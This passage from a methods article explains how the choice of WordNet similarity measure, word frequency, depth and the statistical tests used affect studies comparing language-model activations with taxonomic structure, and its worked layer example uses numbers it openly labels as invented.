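Suppose the activations for the ten-concept taxonomy follow the tree embedding, with links of length 1, and the researcher uses Euclidean distance. For the ten pairs, RSA then gives a Spearman correlation of 1 with path length and 0.90 with Jiang-Conrath. If the researcher instead trains a probe with Jiang-Conrath as its target, the squared length of each link should equal its gain in information content. This gain is 2 for each of the three links from entity down to robin, 4 for the link between dog and poodle, and 1 for the other five. The probe only has to stretch the directions of the first three links by √2 and that of the fourth by 2. Its correlation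 with Jiang-Conrath is then 1, which removes the 0.10 difference between the measures.

The probe can do this because path length and Jiang-Conrath are sums over links. Wu-Palmer divides by the two concepts' total depth and Lin by their total information content, so stretching the links can't reproduce either measure exactly. Comparing probe scores would therefore favour some measures for reasons unrelated to the model.

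When a probe is tested on unseen words, it can compensate for only part of the difference between measures. It can learn the right length for a link high in the hierarchy, such as the one between entity and animal, because many training words are below that link. If a link is above only a test word, the probe has no training example from which to learn its length. How much of the difference remains depends on how the researcher splits the words into training and test sets.

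When Limisiewicz and Mareček let their probe combine BERT's dimensions instead of only stretching them, its correlation with path length rose by 0.26, about three times the typical span across Yang and Yin's eight measures. A published score may therefore depend more on what the probe is allowed to do than on the choice of measure.

Limisiewicz and Mareček also trained probes on randomly generated trees, which have no connection to the words. On the training data, the predicted distances still had a correlation of 0.24 with the distances in the random trees. They suggest that a probe learns some general properties of trees. For example, if X is one link from Y, and Y is one link from Z, then X and Z must be two links apart. A WordNet measure that shares such properties could be easier to fit, whether or not the model contains the taxonomy. But the 0.24 can't simply be subtracted from the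 WordNet result, because that result is for sentences outside the training data.

Their two successful probes also make it harder to say which measure fits BERT better. Wu-Palmer similarity can be calculated from path length and the two depths alone. If the depth result reflects more than the difference between nouns and verbs, BERT's activations therefore contain the information needed for either measure. These probes don't show whether its untrained distances are closer to path length or to Wu-Palmer.

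### Evidence from other comparisons

Comparisons with other kinds of reference can help show which conclusions are likely to hold when the measure changes. In *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023) compared 20 language models and an OpenAI text-embedding model with three sets of vectors for the entities in Wikidata, a large database of facts. The three sets come from BigGraph, TransE and ComplEx, methods that place entities according to their relations in Wikidata. The researchers fitted a linear map from each language model to each set and counted how often a word's correct counterpart was among the 50 nearest entities.

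For OPT-6.7B and common English words, the share was 0.20 with BigGraph, 0.44 with ComplEx and 0.53 with TransE, so the choice of reference can more than double the result. The trend with model size was more stable. Larger models usually did better with all three references, and the fitted trend was upward in 97 percent of the comparisons with BigGraph and TransE and in 88 percent of those with ComplEx.

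Other comparisons did depend on the reference, including which kind of word OPT-6.7B appeared to represent better. It scored higher on common words than on place names with TransE (0.53 to 0.38) and ComplEx (0.44 to 0.33), but higher on place names with BigGraph (0.30 to 0.20).

These three references probably differ from one another more than the WordNet measures do, because they use different training methods and two versions of Wikidata. The sizes of the changes therefore don't apply to WordNet, but a similar pattern is plausible. If the models' activations are similar, changing the measure shifts all their correlations in the same general direction, so a trend across models may remain even if the level of the correlation changes. A comparison between animals and tools is more likely to change with the measure, since the measures treat different parts of the hierarchy differently.

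The choice of distance measure for activations may matter less in practice than you would expect from their geometry. Papadimitriou and Prince measured the distance between two embeddings by correlating the ranks of their dimensions, because a few unusually large dimensions can dominate cosine and Euclidean distance. They repeated their comparison with human similarity ratings using cosine and Euclidean distance, and got nearly identical results. But this comparison covered only selected word pairs, and it didn't test whether cosine and Euclidean distance favour different WordNet measures.

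Studies of brains and of vision tend to use only one WordNet measure, so they offer little direct comparison. *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia* uses Wu-Palmer for its taxonomic matrix, alongside matrices from word2vec, GloVe and ratings of experience. *Independency of Coding for Affective Similarities and for Word Co-occurrences*, another brain study, also uses Wu-Palmer. *Semantic Depth Matters* (2025), which examines the errors of image-recognition networks, uses the depth of the lowest common subsumer alone, assuming that concepts deeper in WordNet are closer in meaning.

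Brain researchers who use Wu-Palmer and language-model researchers who use path length both describe their results as evidence about taxonomic structure. If a brain region correlated more strongly with WordNet than a language model did, the difference could come from the measure, the words, the noise in the recordings or the taxonomy itself. Wu-Palmer and path length agree closely on Yang and Yin's nouns, so the measure might explain only a small part of the difference there. It could explain more on a list where the words differ greatly in depth or where many pairs share only the root as an ancestor.

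## How can a study tell whether its result depends on the measure?

Activations can correlate with a WordNet measure even if they contain no taxonomy. The main reason is word frequency, which enters some of the measures directly. The Jiang-Conrath distance is

JC(x, y) = IC(x) + IC(y) − 2IC(s)

Only the last term depends on how the two concepts are related. The first two are the information content of each concept on its own. For a concept with little below it in the hierarchy, such as robin, information content is roughly the negative logarithm of the word's frequency.

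### What a model without a taxonomy would score

Suppose rarer words had longer vectors and all the vectors were perpendicular. The squared Euclidean distance between two perpendicular vectors is the sum of their squared lengths, so the distance between two words would depend only on how rare each word was. If squared length were proportional to information content, these squared distances would reproduce the first two terms of the formula, up to a constant factor.

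The resulting correlation depends on how much of the variation in Jiang-Conrath comes from those terms. In a hypothetical list of ten categories of 18 words each, the categories meet only at the root, each category concept has an information content of 6, and words in the same category always meet at that concept. The words' own information content has a standard deviation of 2 and is unrelated to category, so IC(x) + IC(y) has a variance of about 8. The last term is 12 for the 9.5 percent of pairs within a category and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 12.4. The expected Pearson correlation is √(8/20.4), or 0.63. Qin and colleagues' correlations for real models, which used path similarity, were all below 0.45.

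Lin's measure also uses the words' information content, but only as a divisor, and Lin similarity is 0 for every pair that meets at the root. If the words have an average information content of 10, the same activations correlate with Lin distance at only about 0.05. The correlation would be higher for many real word lists, because distant pairs in WordNet often meet a few links below the root.

Resnik's measure is IC(s) alone, so its expected correlation is 0, but the correlation can differ from 0 if some categories contain more common words than others. In the ten-pair example, distances equal to IC(x) + IC(y) have a Spearman correlation of 0.47 with Jiang-Conrath and −0.44 with Resnik. The Resnik correlation is negative because the only artifact, car, is a common word, so these distances place it close to the animals.

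Frequency could also bring the activations of words with similar frequency closer together. The distance between two words would then follow the size of the difference in their information content rather than the sum. This would hardly affect results with Jiang-Conrath, because the sum and the size of the difference are uncorrelated if the values are spread evenly on both sides of their average. In the ten-pair example, the Spearman correlation between the size of the difference and Jiang-Conrath is 0.08. A study therefore needs to check for both patterns.

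### Frequency in real embeddings

Papadimitriou and Prince tested for the second pattern in the embeddings of Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B. They ranked words by frequency in C4, a large collection of web text, and built a matrix in which the distance between two words was their difference in rank. The embeddings' correlation with this matrix rose gradually throughout training, while their correlations with meaning and grammar mostly levelled off about 15 percent of the way through. The correlation with a matrix based on raw counts showed no steady trend. Raw counts can differ by billions between words, so a few very common words dominate that matrix.

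If a study tracked a WordNet correlation during training, frequency could therefore change the result after the semantic structure had settled. Papadimitriou and Prince acknowledge that their method can't separate frequency from some other properties they tested, such as whether a word is a function word or a content word.

They also found that only the 100 most common words lost all trace of their random starting vectors. Most nouns in a WordNet study are rarer than that, so some of the variation in the distances between them is left over from before training. This leftover variation should lower the correlation with every measure, especially for lists of rare words.

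The study found that cosine and Euclidean distance give nearly the same results as its own distance, but it didn't check this for frequency. Euclidean distance is most likely to differ there, because it is the only one of the three that depends on a vector's length.

The evidence on how vector length varies with token frequency is mixed. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter vectors than rare ones, a pattern that would raise a correlation with Jiang-Conrath. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) examined OLMo-1B early in training, after 20 billion tokens. In its output embedding, length increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then decreased. In its separate input embedding, nearly all the vectors still had about the same length. Length could therefore raise the correlation,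 lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the model, the embedding and the range of frequencies.

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, but word frequency may still affect it. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that cosines between BERT's activations understate the similarity of frequent words relative to human judgements, even after controlling for the number of senses. *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (2023) suggests that the cause may be the greater length of frequent words' vectors in BERT. Cosine therefore puts common words too far apart, while Jiang-Conrath puts rare words far apart. This mismatch should lower the correlation between the two measures, which a researcher could mistake for weak taxonomic structure in the model.

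### Generality and concreteness

Path length has the same form as Jiang-Conrath, with depth in place of information content. A model's distances could therefore correlate with path length because the model gives specific words longer vectors than general ones, even if it doesn't group words by kind. Suppose that each category concept in the list of ten categories is 6 links deep and that the words' depths have a standard deviation of only 1 link. Distances that depended only on the sum of the two words' depths would then have a correlation of 0.37 with path length. Wu-Palmer is less affected by depth on this list for the same reason as Lin, because it is 0 for every pair whose only shared ancestor is the root.

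In Nava and Wyart's theory, the strongest direction in the word vectors for a regular tree has the same value for every concept at a given depth, so it doesn't distinguish one branch from another. In their example of plants and animals, however, the value was also nearly the same at every depth, so this direction would contribute little to the distances between words.

Concreteness is harder to classify as a confound, because the split between physical and abstract entities is part of WordNet. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* shows how much concreteness can matter. Forty volunteers picked the odd one out from sets of three German nouns, covering all 9,880 combinations of 40 words. The study turned their choices into a dissimilarity matrix and compared it with word vectors from five models. Spearman correlations ranged from 0.14 for GPT-2 to 0.53 for word2vec.

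The researchers then used several hundred other words to learn how concreteness predicts each dimension of a vector, and subtracted the prediction from the vectors of the 40 test words. The correlations fell by 20.6 percent on average, so most of the agreement remained. Removing frequency, word length or similarity of spelling never lowered a correlation by more than 7.6 percent. The 20.6 percent is not a general estimate, because the researchers had chosen many of the words to be clearly concrete or clearly abstract.

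If a study claims only that a model separates broad kinds, the division between concrete and abstract words is legitimate evidence. If it claims that the model encodes a hierarchy with many levels, the simplest check is to repeat the analysis using only physical entities. Association between words such as *car* and *road* may be a smaller problem. Papadimitriou and Prince found that Pythia's input embeddings correlated with human ratings at 0.56 for similar pairs but only 0.21 for related ones.

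### Controlling for frequency and depth

A partial correlation estimates how closely two tables agree once a third has been taken into account. Let A be the distances between activations, W the WordNet distances, and F a table that contains the combined rarity of each pair of words. If r(A, W) is the correlation between A and W, and so on, the partial correlation is

(r(A, W) − r(A, F) × r(W, F)) / √((1 − r(A, F)²)(1 − r(W, F)²))

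The same formula works for Spearman's correlations. A researcher can control for several tables at once, such as the sum and the difference of the words' log frequencies, by regressing A and W on all of them and correlating the residuals. If possible, the frequencies should come from text similar to the model's training data.

Controlling for frequency also changes what a measure tests. If the frequency control, F, is exactly the sum of the two concepts' information content, IC(x) + IC(y), then Jiang-Conrath distance is F minus twice Resnik's measure. Removing F leaves only the Resnik part, so the two measures have identical partial Pearson correlations once Resnik's is expressed as a distance. Similarly, controlling path length for the sum of the two concepts' depths leaves only the depth of their subsumer. Agreement between Jiang-Conrath and Resnik after controlling for F therefore follows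 from their formulas and is not evidence about the model.

Depth, unlike frequency, is part of the taxonomy. If a model places *animal* and *poodle* far apart because one is much more specific, it has captured part of WordNet's structure, and controlling for depth discards that. Both the uncorrected and corrected results are therefore worth reporting. If the correlation with path length almost disappears after controlling for depth, there is evidence that the model encodes generality but little evidence that it encodes the taxonomy's branches.

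A study can also subtract a property from the vectors, as the concreteness study did, instead of using partial correlation. This works if the property varies along a straight line in the activation space, but it can miss an effect of frequency on vector length. Partial correlation uses the distances themselves, so it can detect that effect, but only if F has the right form.

A third option is to repeat the analysis within narrow bands of word frequency. *From Associations to Activations* did this with 5,000 nouns, comparing eight models' activations with similarities derived from the models' own word choices. The average correlation was 0.37 for the rarest third of the nouns, 0.44 for the middle third and 0.47 for the most common third. Those similarities didn't come from WordNet, but the result shows that two word lists can give different correlations just because one contains more common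 words.

### Choosing the measures in advance

The researcher should choose the primary measure before seeing any results, based on the claim and the activation distance. For example, a researcher would use path length to test whether Euclidean distance grows with the number of is-a links, and Resnik to test whether a model groups words by their most specific shared category. If a different measure gives a higher correlation, the researcher should report that result but still test the original claim with the primary measure.

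Five measures are enough to check whether the result depends on the measure: path length, Wu-Palmer, Resnik, Lin and Jiang-Conrath. Leacock-Chodorow gives the same result as path length when the study uses a rank correlation. Correlating the five WordNet tables with one another before calculating any activation distances also helps, because getting the same result from two nearly identical tables is not evidence of robustness.

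A study should use the same software, WordNet version, corpus and synsets for every measure. Otherwise, a difference between two measures' results could come from any of these. Resnik, Lin and Jiang-Conrath also depend on corpus counts, so a study that relies on one of them should repeat the analysis with counts from a second corpus.

### Shuffling and resampling words

When a researcher shuffles the words in one table to test whether a correlation could be due to chance, the rows and columns have to move together, so that each word keeps its whole set of distances but under another word's name. *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes*, a brain-imaging study, did this 5,000 times for each comparison. If k of the N shuffled correlations are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

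p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

Shuffling the individual pairs instead would greatly overstate the significance of a correlation. If the 16,110 pairs were independent, chance correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.008. But if each entry in both tables depends mostly on a separate term for each of its two words, as Jiang-Conrath distances can, the effective sample size is closer to 180, the number of words, and the standard deviation is about 0.075. A correlation of 0.05 would then look highly significant when the pairs are shuffled, even though it is within one standard deviation of zero.

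Even a correct shuffle doesn't rule out word frequency as the explanation for a result, because it tests only whether the two tables are related at all. The perpendicular vectors described earlier would easily pass this test. One solution is to shuffle words only within narrow frequency bands. The shuffled tables then keep most of their relationship with frequency, so a result that depends only on frequency will no longer stand out from the shuffled results.

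A correlation above zero is weak evidence for a particular measure. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out that even very different representations tend to correlate positively, because items that are very similar in one are often similar in others. A better test is whether the chosen measure correlates more strongly than its competitors, including simple tables based on word frequency or spelling.

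To compare two measures, a study can use the bootstrap, as Nili and colleagues do, instead of shuffling. They explain that shuffling simulates a case in which the tables are unrelated, whereas this comparison needs one in which both tables are equally related to the activations. From a list of 180 words, a researcher draws 180 at random with replacement, so some words repeat and others are missing, and recalculates the correlations. The researcher has to leave out pairs of a word with itself, because their distance is 0 in every table and would raise every correlation. The spread over thousands of draws shows how much the result would vary with another sample of words.

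Nili and colleagues warned that simple bootstrap tests are slightly too optimistic. In later simulations in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, resampling the items estimated the uncertainty accurately with 40 or more items and overestimated it with fewer. If the words come from ten categories and the claim extends to other categories, the researcher should resample whole categories, which will usually give a wider range.

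To avoid repeats, the brain-imaging study drew subsamples of 90 percent of the items without replacement. These subsamples overlap so much that their results vary less than those from new samples would. For a simple average, the standard error is 3 times the standard deviation across subsamples.

To compare two measures, a researcher should apply both to the same resampled words and record the difference each time. Suppose the two measures give correlations of 0.34 and 0.31, each with a standard error of 0.04. If the words were resampled separately for each measure, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.057, and the gap of 0.03 would look negligible. But an unusually easy set of words tends to raise both correlations. If the two correlations correlate at 0.95 across shared resamples, the standard error of the difference is only about 0.013, less than half the gap.

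### Many layers, several measures and ties

With five measures and 32 layers, a study runs 160 tests. Even if the activations were unrelated to WordNet, about eight tests would be significant at the 5 percent level on average. The software from both groups can correct for multiple comparisons by controlling either the chance of any false positive or the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

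Another method is to apply each shuffle to all five WordNet tables, calculate all 160 correlations and keep the largest. A real correlation is significant if it exceeds 95 percent of these maxima. The measures have different numbers of ties, so it is best to divide each correlation by its own standard deviation across the shuffles first. This method is less strict than treating the 160 tests as independent, because it accounts for neighbouring layers and similar measures giving similar results.

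Significance tests don't correct the size of the best result, which is too high on average because it is the maximum of many. A study can avoid this bias by choosing the layer with one set of words and reporting its correlation on another. *From Associations to Activations* split its words this way for its regressions, with 80 percent in one set and 20 percent in the other, and formed pairs only within each set. Splitting the pairs instead could have put the same word in both sets.

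A study should also report the highest rho-a or tau-a that ties allow for each measure, which is the score the measure's WordNet table gets when compared with itself. A rho-a of 0.30 means more if the maximum is 0.6 than if it is 1. However, dividing each score by its maximum is a poor way to compare measures, because for tau-a it gives gamma, which can favour a measure for making fewer predictions.

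### When the best layer changes with the measure

Suppose a researcher uses the list of ten categories to find which layer of a 32-layer model encodes the taxonomy most strongly, with path length as the primary measure. The correlation peaks at layer 10 with path length but at layer 24 with Jiang-Conrath. These figures are invented. The correlations are Pearson so that the formula for partial correlation with IC(x) + IC(y) is exact.

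| Measure | Layer 10 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Wu-Palmer | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Lin | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Resnik | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Jiang-Conrath | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Jiang-Conrath, controlling for frequency | 0.31 | 0.23 |

The researcher first has to check whether the disagreement between measures could be due to the sample of words. Between layers 10 and 24, the score under Jiang-Conrath rises by 0.09 and the score under path length falls by 0.08, so the two changes differ by 0.17. Bootstrapping over words gives a confidence interval for this difference. If the interval includes 0, the data don't establish that the best layer depends on the measure, and the study should report a range of plausible layers.

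Suppose the interval excludes 0. The next step is to look for a reason, and the pattern suggests frequency, since the only measure that favours layer 24 is the one most exposed to it. In this example, the activation distances have a correlation of 0.05 with IC(x) + IC(y) at layer 10 and 0.30 at layer 24. Jiang-Conrath has a correlation of 0.63 with the same sum. Its partial correlation at layer 24 is therefore

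(0.36 − 0.30 × 0.63) / √((1 − 0.30²)(1 − 0.63²)) = 0.23

Jiang-Conrath gives 0.36 at layer 24 and 0.31 at layer 10, which reverses the order of the layers under the primary measure. The study can conclude that layer 10 matches the taxonomy better than layer 24 under the primary measure, and that Jiang-Conrath's higher value at layer 24 comes from word frequency. It should not report that the taxonomy is strongest at layer 24 just because 0.36 is the highest number in the table.

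If layer 24 still correlated best with Jiang-Conrath after the correction, frequency would not explain the disagreement. Layer 24 would also correlate best with Resnik after the same correction, because the two partial correlations are identical. The layers would then differ in which parts of the hierarchy they match, and the study could name a best layer only for a particular measure. Comparing the results by category might show where the difference arises.

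The best layer can also depend on the context in which the words appear. *From Associations to Activations* found that activations agreed best with the models' forced choices about 30 percent of the way through the network when each word appeared in a short prompt, such as a question about its meaning. When each word's activations were averaged over 50 natural sentences, the best agreement came about 72 percent of the way through. A study that uses only one kind of context can't show whether its best layer is a property of the model or of the context.

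Even if every measure favoured layer 10, the taxonomy might be just as easy to recover from layer 24. Later layers may add information about context or the next word, which would change the distances and lower the correlation without removing the taxonomy. A trained probe could test for this.
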